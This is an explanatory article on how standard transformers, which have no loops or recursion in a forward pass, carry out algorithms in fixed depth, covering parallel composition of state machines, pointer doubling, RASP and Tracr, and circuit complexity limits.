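# Fixed-depth parallel computation in transformers: how networks without loops or recursion carry out algorithms

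## What happens in one forward pass, and which loops are missing?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) notes that it underlies nearly all of the most advanced AI systems. The network is a stack of layers, often several dozen, and a standard transformer sends every piece of its input through every layer exactly once. The computation is parallel because the network handles all the pieces at the same time, and fixed-depth because the number of steps that must happen one after another is the same for ten words as for a million.

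Most algorithms that people write down repeat steps as many times as the input requires. Long division, for example, repeats a step until no digits remain. Programs express such procedures with loops, functions that call themselves, and jumps from one instruction to another. One run of a standard transformer contains none of these, yet transformers can add numbers and sort lists. Researchers in theoretical computer science and in interpretability, which studies what trained networks compute internally, investigate how transformers do this and where they fail. This also matters to AI safety researchers, because a model that cannot fit a long computation into one run has to write down intermediate steps, which people may be able to read.

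### The parts of the machine

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) describes the usual vocabulary as common word segments, such as "cious" and "ing", and whole frequent words, such as "is". Each token in the input occupies one position. The network looks up the token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. It also needs the token's position, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same tokens. The original transformer added a second vector for the position, but many newer models bring the position in during attention instead.

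Researchers call the vector at each position the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds a result to it, so after each layer it equals the starting vector plus everything added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and what one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it.

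Each layer has two steps. The attention step moves information between positions. At every position $t$ it multiplies the residual stream by learned matrices to make three shorter vectors, a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$. It then compares the query at $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to and including $t$, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$\alpha_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_u/\sqrt{d})}$$

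Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The layer multiplies the weighted average of the values, $\sum_s \alpha_{t,s} v_s$, by one more matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at $t$. If the position of "it" gives nearly all its weight to "trophy", information about the trophy moves to the position of "it". The restriction to $s \le t$, called the causal mask, prevents any position from using later text. A layer runs many of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

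The feed-forward step works on each position separately and consists of many units called neurons. Each neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own input vector and applies a simple nonlinear function such as $\max(0, x)$. It then multiplies its output vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*, a walk-through of the whole network as program code, uses the sizes of OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3: 96 layers, 96 heads in each layer, 12,288 numbers in the residual stream at each position, and 49,152 neurons in each feed-forward step.

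After the last layer, a matrix converts the vector at each position into one score per vocabulary entry, and the network turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. A forward pass is one run from input tokens to these probabilities.

### The pass written as a program

Let X stand for the residual streams of all positions together and L for the number of layers. Leaving out a normalisation step that rescales the vectors, the forward pass is this program:

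```
X = embed(tokens) + embed(positions)
X = X + attention_1(X);   X = X + feedforward_1(X)
X = X + attention_2(X);   X = X + feedforward_2(X)
...
X = X + attention_L(X);   X = X + feedforward_L(X)
return next_token_probabilities(X)
```

The L lines in the middle each run once, from top to bottom. Phuong and Hutter fit the same computation into 11 lines of pseudocode by using a `for` statement over the layers. This statement is only shorthand for L separate lines, because its upper limit is a constant that the designers chose before training and its body uses different weights each time. The code in Made of Bugs also loops over positions, but the order of those iterations doesn't affect the result.

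Repetition in a transformer can run along three different directions, and they behave very differently.

**Across positions**, a transformer reuses its weights many times. The matrices in `attention_1` are the same at every position, so an input of 1,000 tokens uses them 1,000 times. Layer 5 at position 1,000 needs layer 4's outputs from earlier positions but not layer 5's, so the hardware can process all the positions at once. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) therefore classifies the standard transformer as convolutional, meaning that it applies the same weights at every position, but not recurrent.

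**Across layers**, the standard design has no repetition. In the notation of *Random Recursive Models* (2026), a four-layer network computes $f_4 \circ f_3 \circ f_2 \circ f_1$, with four separately learned functions, whereas a recursive network would compute $f \circ f \circ f \circ f$. Some recent models are exceptions. *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a reference collection of model designs, describes GLM-5.4, from November 2026, as running layers 27 to 54 twice.

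Generating text involves a true loop, outside the forward pass. The software around the network picks a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the network again, until the network produces a token that means "end". Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, call this an "outer-loop". The number of rounds can depend on the data, and the chosen token is the only new information passed from one round to the next.

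Some current models mix standard attention with other kinds of layer. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, has 16 attention layers and 48 DeltaNet layers, which carry a running summary from each position to the next. The discussion below covers only networks built from attention and feed-forward steps.

### What a loop, a recursive call and a branch would need

The number of times a while-loop repeats can depend on the data. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers divides the larger by the smaller, then repeats with the smaller number and the remainder until the remainder is zero. This takes one division for 90 and 45 but nine for 89 and 55. In one forward pass, a 32-layer transformer applies the same 32 layers to both pairs, and it cannot check whether the work is finished and go back to an earlier layer if it is not.

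A recursive call needs a stack, which stores unfinished calls and where each one should resume. For example, a program that evaluates nested brackets sets the outer bracket aside, evaluates the inner one, and then returns to the outer one. The residual stream can hold intermediate data, such as how deeply a bracket is nested, but it can't hold a return point that changes which layer runs next, because layer 13 always follows layer 12.

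A branch needs a jump, which lets the machine run one piece of code and skip another. A forward pass has a partial substitute. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to attention and feed-forward steps. RASP has no loops that depend on the input, but it does have an "if". For example, an expression that keeps the letters at even-numbered positions (counting from zero) and puts a dash elsewhere turns "hello" into "h-l-o". Both the letter and the dash exist at every position, and the condition selects between them without changing the order of execution. Zhou and colleagues use a restricted version of RASP in which each line translates into at most one layer, so the network's depth also limits the length of the program it can hold.

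Many large models of 2026 come somewhat closer to a real jump. They split the feed-forward step into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. According to *LLM Architecture Gallery*, Tencent's Hy4 uses 8 of 256 routed experts in nearly every layer, plus one that is always active. The weights that act on a token therefore depend on the data, but every token still passes through the same number of layers, and no router can send it back to an earlier one.

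### How far information can travel

Take a network with three layers and an input of nine tokens, and ask how something at position 1 can influence the prediction at position 9. In each layer, information either stays where it is or moves, through attention, to a later position. Four of the possible routes are:

| Route | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
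| Moves at once | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Moves at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| One stop on the way | 1 | 4 | 9 | 9 |
| Two stops on the way | 1 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

There are 45 such routes, and each crosses exactly three layers. With 9,000 tokens in place of nine, the number of routes from the first position to the last rises to about 40.5 million. Each route still crosses only three layers, so the information can be combined with other information and transformed at most three times. Elhage and colleagues made this description exact for small transformers without feed-forward steps by multiplying out the equations into a sum with one term for each end-to-end path.

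Information cannot move from a later layer to an earlier one within a forward pass, so layer 1 at position 9 cannot use something useful that layer 3 computes at position 4. Korbak and colleagues point out that information can get back to earlier layers only through written text. Many recent models also limit most of their attention layers to a window of nearby tokens, which removes some of the routes information can take without lengthening any. Hy4 has 78 layers and accepts inputs of 1,048,576 tokens.

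The recurrent neural network, the older design for text, loops over the input. It keeps a hidden state, a vector that it updates at each token by $h_t = g(h_{t-1}, u_t)$, where $u_t$ is the input at position $t$ and $g$ is the same learned function every time. It performs 1,000 updates in a row on 1,000 tokens and 100,000 on 100,000 tokens. Extra processors do not help, because each $h_t$ depends on $h_{t-1}$. A 32-layer transformer performs 64 steps in a row at either length, counting attention and feed-forward separately.

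The transformer does not reduce the total amount of computation. Each head compares about 500,000 pairs of positions for those 1,000 tokens, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the input length.

### Why the designers gave up recurrence

Transformers dropped recurrence to make training faster. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, objected that the step-by-step nature of recurrent networks "precludes parallelization within training examples". Because the whole text is available from the start of training, a transformer can predict token 2 from token 1, token 3 from tokens 1 and 2, and so on to the end in a single pass, while the causal mask hides each token from the position that has to predict it. A recurrent network has to move through the text one token at a time. It then has to go back the same way to compute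 the corrections to its weights, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

The smaller of the two translation models that Vaswani and colleagues trained took 12 hours on eight graphics processors. It scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation by BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The best earlier system, a combination of several networks, scored 26.36 and took more than twenty times as much computation to train. At today's scale, the difference in training speed would decide whether training is feasible at all. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) estimates that a plain LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, would need years to train on a trillion tokens, while a contemporary model would need weeks.

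Vaswani and colleagues compared layer types by total computation, the number of operations that must happen in sequence, and the length of the path between distant positions, since short paths make long-range connections easier to learn. They did not compare the range of problems each type can solve, so the missing loop is a side effect of a decision about hardware.

A trained model loses most of this advantage when it generates text. It can process the prompt in one parallel pass. After that, each new token adds another sequential step, as the cost analysis in *Performance Foundations of Parallel &amp; Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) sets out.

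### Gates, depth and width

Theorists study such networks as circuits. A circuit is a set of gates connected by wires that never lead back to an earlier gate. Each gate does one elementary operation on the outputs of other gates. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which is also the number of steps the computation would take with unlimited processors. Its width is the number of gates that can work at once.

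*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) counts the depth of a small network with one input number, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies the nonlinear function, for a depth of 2. In the second, each neuron multiplies (1), adds the four products in pairs (2) and applies the function (1), for a depth of 4. The output multiplies (1) and adds in pairs (2), for a depth of 3, which brings the total to 9. If both hidden layers had 4,000 neurons instead of four, the number of multiplications between them would rise from 16 to 16 million, but the total depth would rise only to 29, because adding 4,000 numbers in pairs takes 12 rounds.

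Whether a transformer has fixed depth depends on how we count steps. If numbers are added in pairs, an attention head that averages over 1,000 positions needs 10 rounds of addition, and longer inputs need more. If a single gate can take any number of inputs, the average takes one step regardless of length. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) counts each internal value of the network as one node, so a transformer's depth depends only on its number of layers, while the size of the circuit grows with the square of the input length.

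Enough width can always replace depth. As Liu and colleagues observe, a network of constant depth could memorise the right answer for every possible input. With 1,000 tokens and two choices for each, it would have to store $2^{1000}$ answers, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A shallow solution is practical only if its width grows moderately with input length, for instance quadratically, and finding one takes some knowledge of the problem's structure.

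## How can a step-by-step algorithm be rewritten without a loop?

A cup-and-ball game shows how a problem's structure can make up for missing depth. Three cups stand at left (L), middle (M) and right (R), with a ball under one of them. Swap A exchanges the left and middle cups, B the middle and right, and C the left and right. Someone makes eight swaps in the order A B A B C C B A, and the task is to say where the ball ends up.

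### One layer per swap

A program would normally solve this with a loop:

```
ball = start
for swap in swaps:
    ball = move(ball, swap)
```

Unrolling replaces the loop with a separate copy of its body for each repetition:

```
ball_1 = move(ball_0, swap_1)
ball_2 = move(ball_1, swap_2)
...
ball_8 = move(ball_7, swap_8)
```

A forward pass with eight layers can carry out these eight lines, one per layer. In layer 5, for example, an attention head fetches the fifth swap, and the feed-forward step computes the ball's new place from its old place and that swap. A ball that starts at L moves through M, R, R, M, M, M, R and R. Liu and colleagues note that a transformer with T layers can always simulate T steps of a recurrent network in this way.

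Depth grows as fast as the number of steps, so a 32-layer network built like this cannot follow a 33rd swap. Packing several swaps into each layer helps only a little. With 100 swaps, ten layers could process ten swaps each if every feed-forward step held a table of all $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ possible runs of ten. With 10,000 swaps, 100 layers would have to process 100 swaps each, and every layer would need a table of $3^{100}$ runs, about $5 \times 10^{47}$.

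### Composing swaps in pairs

A shallower method combines the swaps first and ignores the ball until the end. Each swap can be written as three letters, which give the new place of a ball that was at left, middle or right, in that order. Swap A is then MLR, B is LRM and C is RML. Two swaps in a row can be written the same way. A followed by B is RLM, because a ball at left moves to the middle and then to the right, a ball in the middle moves to the left and stays there, and a ball at right stays and then moves to the middle.

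Nobody needs to know where the ball is to work this out, so four people could handle the four pairs at the same time:

- **Round 1:** A B gives RLM, A B gives RLM, C C gives LMR (no change), and B A gives MRL.
- **Round 2:** RLM followed by RLM gives MRL, and LMR followed by MRL gives MRL.
- **Round 3:** MRL followed by MRL gives RLM.

The first letter of the result is R, so a ball that starts at left ends at right, as before. The method takes seven compositions, the same number as combining the swaps one after another, but it needs only three rounds because the compositions within a round can run at the same time. Sixteen swaps take four rounds and a million take 20. The method works because composition is associative, meaning $(f \circ g) \circ h = f \circ (g \circ h)$, so grouping the swaps differently doesn't change the result. Their order still matters, since A then B gives RLM while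 B then A gives MRL.

The pairing above yields only the final result. A transformer can compute the result after every swap in the same three layers, using a parallel algorithm that Hillis and Steele described in 1986. In layer $l$, every position combines its own map with the map $2^{l-1}$ places back, which means 1, 2 and then 4 places:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
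| Swap | A | B | A | B | C | C | B | A |
| Start | MLR | LRM | MLR | LRM | RML | RML | LRM | MLR |
| After layer 1 (1 back) | MLR | RLM | MRL | RLM | RLM | LMR | MRL | MRL |
| After layer 2 (2 back) | MLR | RLM | RML | MRL | LMR | RLM | LMR | MRL |
| After layer 3 (4 back) | MLR | RLM | RML | MRL | MLR | MRL | RML | RLM |

After layer 1, the map at position 7 covers swaps 6 and 7, and after layer 2 it covers swaps 4 to 7. Layer 3 then adds swaps 1 to 3 from position 3. The first letters in the last row are M, R, R, M, M, M, R, R, which is the ball's path in the unrolled version. The network finishes in fewer steps but does more work in total, with 17 compositions instead of seven.

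Liu and colleagues specify attention weights that retrieve the two maps to be composed at each position. They encode each position as a point on a circle. One head rotates the points by the angle that corresponds to 1, 2 or 4 places, so that the attention score is highest at exactly that distance, and a second head attends to the position itself. For an input of length T, neighbouring points are so close together that their scores differ by only about $5/T^2$, so the weights have to magnify the scores greatly before one position gets nearly all the attention. The feed-forward step then composes the two maps.

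### Every finite-state machine has a shallow version

The cup game is an example of a finite-state machine. Such a machine has a finite set of states $Q$, a finite set of inputs $\Sigma$, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state:

$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t)$$

Here $Q$ is {L, M, R}, $\Sigma$ is {A, B, C}, and $\delta(\text{L}, \text{A}) = \text{M}$. The inputs don't have to be reversible. For example, an instruction to put the ball under the left cup, wherever it was before, would have the map LLL, which composes with other maps in the same way. Programs that check whether a text fits a simple pattern are also finite-state machines.

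Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the number of steps. They prove in Theorem 1 that every finite-state machine has one. For a machine with $|Q|$ states and any number of steps $T$, a transformer with $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers can output the state after each step. It needs two attention heads, $2|Q| + 2$ numbers in the residual stream at each position (eight for the three cups), and a feed-forward width that grows with $|Q|^2$.

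By this count, 32 layers would be deep enough for about four billion steps. The number of states limits the method, because each map has one entry per state. A program with 64 bits of memory can be in $2^{64}$ states, about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$, and no network could store a map that large. Pairwise composition therefore suits long computations only if they use very little memory or their maps have a more compact description.

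### When one layer is enough

Some problems can be solved in less than logarithmic depth. With two cups, every instruction is either "swap" or "leave", and the ball ends up under the other cup only if the number of swaps is odd. Determining whether a count is odd or even is called the parity problem. The order of the instructions doesn't matter, so the network only has to count the swaps.

One transformer layer can compute whether the number of swaps is odd or even. An attention head that gives equal weight to all positions averages the inputs, which are 1 for "swap" and 0 for "leave". Five swaps in eight instructions give 5/8, which the feed-forward step turns into "odd". However, under the causal mask the average at position $t$ divides by $t$, so the same count gives different averages at different positions. Liu and colleagues add a dummy position that absorbs the right share of the attention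 to make the output always the count divided by $2T$.

Without a loop, the algorithm needs a wide feed-forward step. The answer switches between even and odd with every additional swap, so the step needs neurons for each possible number of swaps. For T instructions, its width is 8T, or 8,000 neurons for 1,000 instructions.

Counting each kind of swap is not enough for three cups, because A B and B A contain the same swaps and give different results. A little arithmetic gets around this. Number the places 0, 1 and 2, and calculate modulo 3, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 3. Swap A then sends a ball at $x$ to $1 - x$, B sends it to $0 - x$, and C sends it to $2 - x$. If $s_t$ is the number that belongs to swap $t$ (1 for A, 0 for B, 2 for C), eight swaps give

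$$x_8 = s_8 - s_7 + s_6 - s_5 + s_4 - s_3 + s_2 - s_1 + x_0 \pmod 3$$

For A B A B C C B A, this is $1 - 0 + 2 - 2 + 0 - 1 + 0 - 1 + x_0 = x_0 - 1$. A ball that starts at place 0 ends at $-1$, which is 2 modulo 3, the right-hand place. The order of the swaps now affects only which terms are added and which are subtracted.

Liu and colleagues explain the general method with a car on a circular road, which obeys the commands "reverse direction" and "advance by $i$". The three cups correspond to a road with three places. The network needs four layers:

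1. Count the reversals so far, modulo 2, to find the direction at each moment.
2. Put a plus or minus sign on each "advance", according to the direction.
3. Add up the signed advances, modulo the length of the road.
4. Convert the sum back into the car's actual position.

Four layers are enough for any number of steps, as long as the feed-forward steps are wide enough to handle the possible sums. With more than 16 swaps, this takes fewer layers than composing them in pairs.

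### Breaking machines into simple parts

The car solution splits one machine into two counters, the second of which depends on the first. A theorem in algebra shows that every finite-state machine can be split in a similar way. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved it in a joint thesis in 1962, and *Complexity of Finite Semigroups* (Margolis, Rhodes and Schilling, 2025) surveys the work that followed.

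The theorem uses two kinds of parts. The first is a one-bit memory that each input sets to 0, sets to 1 or leaves unchanged. The second is a simple group, a set of reversible operations that cannot be broken down into smaller groups. The parts form a cascade, in which each part receives only the input and the states of earlier parts. This suits a transformer well, since information in a forward pass also flows only from earlier layers to later ones. Liu and colleagues compare the decomposition to factoring whole numbers into primes. In both cases, knowing that the parts exist does not give a quick way to find them.

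One layer can also simulate a memory. An attention head gives a low score to every "leave" and a slightly higher score to later positions than to earlier ones, so it selects the most recent "set" instruction and copies its value. The network can then combine resets with shuffles. Suppose that after the fourth swap someone moves the ball to the left cup. Only swaps 5 to 8 now matter, but the network's running results all start at swap 1. The two needed here are MRL for swaps 1 to 4 and RLM for swaps 1 to 8. Undoing the first result and then applying the second gives MRL, the effect of swaps 5 to 8 alone, so the ball ends in the middle.

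A machine is solvable if all the groups in its decomposition can be built from counters that return to zero after reaching a fixed number. Liu and colleagues prove in Theorem 2 that a transformer can simulate any solvable machine with a depth of order $|Q|^2 \log |Q|$, regardless of input length. A machine that tracks three or four shuffled cups is solvable, but one that tracks five freely shuffled cups is not, and theorists believe that no solution of constant depth and reasonable width exists for it.

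The theorem allows very wide networks. The cascade can have up to $2^{|Q|}$ parts, and the bound on the feed-forward width contains the term $|Q|^{2^{|Q|}}$, which for only five states is $5^{32}$, or about $2 \times 10^{22}$. The bound has to cover the worst possible machine, and some machines, such as the three cups, need far less width. Still, the theorem is better read as a statement about which solutions exist than as a practical guide to building them.

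Two papers from 2026 question whether these are the right parts for transformers. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports that transformers fail to generalize the one-bit memory to inputs longer than those they were trained on, yet succeed on some counting tasks with infinitely many states, which the Krohn–Rhodes theorem does not cover. The failure is consistent with Theorem 2, because the memory that Liu and colleagues built has attention weights that grow with T, so a network made for 100 steps differs from one made for 1,000. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) uses a refinement from 1973 that splits the memory into two smaller units, and a different type of attention head can implement each one.

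### A walk between two walls

The general decomposition is deeper than necessary for the machine in Theorem 3. This machine is a walker that moves left or right along a row of $n$ places and stays put when a step would lead into a wall. Adding up the steps can give the wrong position, because steps into a wall do not count, and whether a step runs into a wall depends on everything before it.

Liu and colleagues found a two-layer solution that locates the walker's last contact with a wall. Take three places, numbered 0 to 2, and a walker who starts at 0 and receives the steps right, right, right, left, left, right. The algorithm proceeds as follows:

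1. Add up the steps as if there were no walls. The running sums are 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 2.
2. Go back from the end until the sums include three different values, one for each place. This stretch begins at step 3, and its sums are 3, 2, 1, 2.
3. Find the highest and the lowest sum in the stretch, and see which came later. Here the highest is 3, at step 3, and the lowest is 1, at step 5.
4. Since the lowest came later, the walker was at the left wall after step 5. Add the steps taken since then, which gives $0 + 1 = 1$.

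The walker ends at place 1, while the plain sum gives 2. The method works because a net movement of two places to the left, in a row of three places, must end at the left wall wherever it began. If the highest sum had come later, the walker would have been at the right wall.

The first layer computes all the running sums with one averaging head, as for parity. In the second layer, separate heads search for the latest position with each nearby value of the sum. The number of heads grows with $n$, and the feed-forward width grows with $T$. The result relies on an operation that takes the maximum of many numbers at once. Without it, the feed-forward step needs either more internal stages or a width that grows exponentially with $n$.

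The methods so far trade depth for width in different ways:

| Method | Works for | Layers for T steps | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling | every finite-state machine | T | enough for one transition |
| Pairwise composition (Theorem 1) | every finite-state machine | $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ | of order $\lvert Q\rvert^2$ |
| Cascade of simple parts (Theorem 2) | solvable machines | of order $\lvert Q\rvert^2 \log \lvert Q\rvert$ | more than exponential in $\lvert Q\rvert$, and proportional to T |
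| Last contact with a wall (Theorem 3) | walk on a row of $n$ places | 2 | heads of order $n$, neurons of order T |
| Count and take the remainder | parity | 1 | of order T |

### Following a chain of references

In the cup game, the designer fixes in advance how far back each layer looks. Many algorithms instead follow references, where each lookup gives the location of the next. For example, a program might trace a family tree from child to parent to grandparent. This seems to rule out parallel work, since the program can't look up the grandparent before finding the parent.

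Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, studied a simple version called k-hop lookup. One hop finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and moves to the token right after it. In the string "baebcabebdea", the last token is "a". The previous "a" is followed by "b", so one hop leads to that "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops lead to "c".

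The parallel method is known as pointer doubling. Every position first finds its own one-hop target. In the next layer, each position looks up the target of its target, so that all pointers now span two hops, and further layers extend them to four and eight:

$$\text{find}^{2j}(i) = \text{find}^{j}(\text{find}^{j}(i))$$

Suppose position 40 points to 31, 31 to 22, 22 to 9, and 9 to 4. After one round of doubling, 40 points to 22 and 22 points to 4. After the second, 40 points to 4, which is four hops away. Position 22 computes its own two-hop target in the first round, whether or not another position will use it, so position 40 can use it in the second. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) splits the number of hops, $k$, into powers of two so that the method works for any $k$. Thirteen hops, for example, become jumps of eight, four and one.

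Sanford and colleagues proved that $\lfloor \log_2 k \rfloor + 2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, with a single attention head per layer and a residual stream whose size does not grow with the input. Six layers are therefore enough for 16 hops, and 11 for 1,000. In the networks they trained, each extra layer also roughly doubled the number of hops the network could follow.

They also showed that much shallower solutions are unlikely. The argument rests on a conjecture about networks of computers that exchange messages in rounds. It says that telling one ring of $N$ nodes from two rings of half the size should take a number of rounds that grows with $\log N$. If this is true, a transformer of moderate width needs a depth of order $\log k$ for k-hop lookup. Recurrent networks need about $k$ layers unless they are very wide, because they read the text once from beginning to end and cannot go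 back to an earlier place when a reference turns up later.

The same kind of growth appears in searches through graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) describes a network with $k$ layers that searches $1 + 2^{k-3}$ links ahead, or nine links for six layers and 129 for ten. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), the reach triples with each layer. Two-layer networks could determine whether two points were connected up to a distance of nine links, and three-layer networks up to 27.

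### Branches: compute both sides and select

Like the "if" in RASP, a branch in a forward pass computes both sides and keeps one result. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, give a version that takes two neurons. If $p$ is 1 or 0, and $x$ and $y$ lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\text{if}(p, x, y) = \max(0,\, x + p - 1) + \max(0,\, y - p)$$

With $p = 1$, the first term equals $x$ and the second is zero, because $y - 1$ cannot be positive. With $p = 0$, the first term is zero and the second equals $y$.

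A transformer can fetch the token one place back by using two attention heads and a conditional. The only position encoding it needs is one that alternates between $-1$ and $+1$. One head attends to the latest even-numbered position, and the other attends to the latest odd-numbered position. The first fetches the correct token when the current position is odd, and the second does so when it is even. Both heads run at every position, and the conditional discards the wrong token.

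Selection computes both sides of a branch, so it saves no time even if the condition always picks the shorter one. The network needs enough depth for the longer side and enough width for both. With 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row, each leading to different code, it would need room for about a million pieces of code.

Selection makes it possible to unroll a loop even when the number of steps depends on the data. The network contains enough copies of the step for the worst case, and each copy either performs the step or, if the work is finished, passes its input on unchanged. Euclid's method never needs more than nine divisions for two-digit numbers, so nine copies are enough. For 90 and 45, the first copy finds the answer and the other eight pass it on. For recursion, the designer similarly has to set a maximum number of nested calls beforehand, because the network computes both sides of every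 branch, and a function that calls itself on one side would otherwise keep calling itself forever.

### A programming language for transformers

RASP, Weiss and colleagues' language, lets people write such solutions without choosing weights. Every variable is a sequence with one value per position. Two operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together model an attention head. `select` compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition. For each position, `aggregate` then averages the values at the positions marked for it.

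Sorting is a good example, since the usual methods loop over a list and move one number at a time. This RASP program sorts a list of different numbers in four lines:

```
smaller  = select(tokens, tokens, <)
rank     = selector_width(smaller)
move     = select(rank, indices, ==)
sorted   = aggregate(move, tokens)
```

For the input 4, 9, 2, 7, the first line marks, for each number, all the smaller numbers in the list. The second counts the marks, which gives 1, 3, 0, 2. These are the numbers' places in the sorted list, counting from zero. The third line matches each place with the number that belongs there: place 0 with the 2, place 1 with the 4, and so on. The last line fetches the numbers, which gives 2, 4, 7, 9. All the places can be computed at the same time, because none depends on another. The program needs attention without a causal mask, since the first place has to receive the 2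 from later in the list.

The second line needs a workaround because attention produces averages, not counts. The network adds a marker token at the start of the input, gives it the value 1 and all other positions the value 0, and has each position attend to the marker as well as to the smaller numbers. If a number has three smaller ones, the average over those three and the marker is 1/4, and the feed-forward step can recover the count, three, from this average.

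A RASP program also shows how large a network it needs. Each `aggregate` takes a head in some layer after all its inputs are ready, so the longest chain of dependent operations determines the number of layers. For sorting, this gives two layers with one head each. Weiss and colleagues compared such predictions with trained networks. For reversing a text, the prediction was also two layers, and networks of that size reached 99.9% accuracy, while one-layer networks reached only 23.1%. For sorting, however, one-layer networks still reached 99.0%. The texts used a small alphabet, and these networks apparently just counted each letter and wrote the letters out in order. A program therefore shows how many layers are enough, but a different program for the same task may need fewer.

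RASP does not produce weights, so Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that translates RASP programs into transformer weights. Tracr represents the program as a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It translates each operation into an attention head or a block of neurons, and assigns it to a layer according to the longest path from the input to that operation. Each variable gets its own part of the residual stream.

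One example program computes, at every position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". The compiled network has 14 numbers in its residual stream. Twelve represent the input, one records whether the current token is "x", and one holds the answer. The network has two layers, each with an attention step followed by a feed-forward step, but the program uses only two of these four steps. The first attention step is unused because the program begins with a feed-forward operation, and the last feed-forward step is unused because the second attention step completes the computation.

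Researchers know exactly how a compiled network works, so they can use it to test interpretability methods. A method that cannot recover a known program is unlikely to explain an unknown one correctly. The test is limited because compiled networks are much tidier than trained ones, so Lindner and colleagues also compressed some of them, forcing variables to share space in the residual stream. Tracr leaves out the normalisation step of ordinary transformers and does not support all of RASP.

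The *Cookbook* works closer to the hardware than RASP. It collects constructions from many papers, gives the weight matrices for each, and states whether the result is exact. One recipe lets a position look up the value at any position $q$ by giving each position $j$ the score

$$2qj - j^2 = q^2 - (q - j)^2$$

This is highest at $j = q$ and needs only a few numbers per position, however long the input is. Using a separate number for each possible position would need a residual stream with as many dimensions as the input has positions.

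The recipes compute addition, maximum and the conditional above exactly, but they only approximate comparison. A test of whether $x$ is greater than zero jumps from 0 to 1, while neurons of the form $\max(0, x)$ can compute only functions without jumps. The recipe of Yang and colleagues therefore gives an intermediate value whenever $x$ lies between zero and a chosen tolerance. This matters for counting because attention represents a count as a fraction of the input length. Counts that differ by one are 0.01 apart in an input of 100 tokens but only 0.000001 apart in an input of a million, so a tolerance that is safe for the short input can fail on the long one.

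## Which problems cannot be flattened into a fixed number of layers?

A fixed number of layers is enough to track three or four shuffled cups, however many swaps there are. Nobody has found a fixed-depth network that can track five, and there are good reasons to think that none of moderate width exists. These reasons come from circuit complexity, the branch of theoretical computer science that classifies problems by the size and depth of the circuits that can solve them.

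### Four classes of problems

A circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so theorists use a separate circuit for each input length $n$ and ask how the circuits grow with $n$. The number of gates may grow like $n^2$ or $n^3$ but not like $2^n$, which rules out storing every answer. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define AC0 and TC0 this way, and Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, add NC1:

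| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant depth; AND, OR and NOT gates, with any number of inputs to AND and OR | adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | the same, plus majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1 | multiplying two numbers |
| NC1 | depth that grows with $\log n$; AND and OR gates with two inputs, and NOT gates | tracking five shuffled cups |
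| P | any algorithm whose running time grows at most like a power of $n$ | finding out what follows from rules of the form "if A and B, then C" |

A circuit can find all the carries in an addition at once, even though a carry can travel from the last digit to the first. In binary, a carry reaches a column exactly when some column further right has two 1s and every column in between has at least one. In 0111 + 0001, the rightmost column has two 1s and the next two have one each, so a carry reaches the leftmost column. Separate gates can check every possible starting column at the same time, and one OR gate combines the results.

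AC0 circuits cannot count, however. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in the early 1980s that no AC0 circuit family can compute parity, and none can compute majority, for the same reason. Circuits with majority gates can count in very little depth. A majority gate can be adapted to test whether at least $k$ inputs are 1, and a row of these gates, one for each $k$, gives the exact count. If five of eight inputs are 1, the gates for $k = 1$ to 5 output 1 and the other three output 0.

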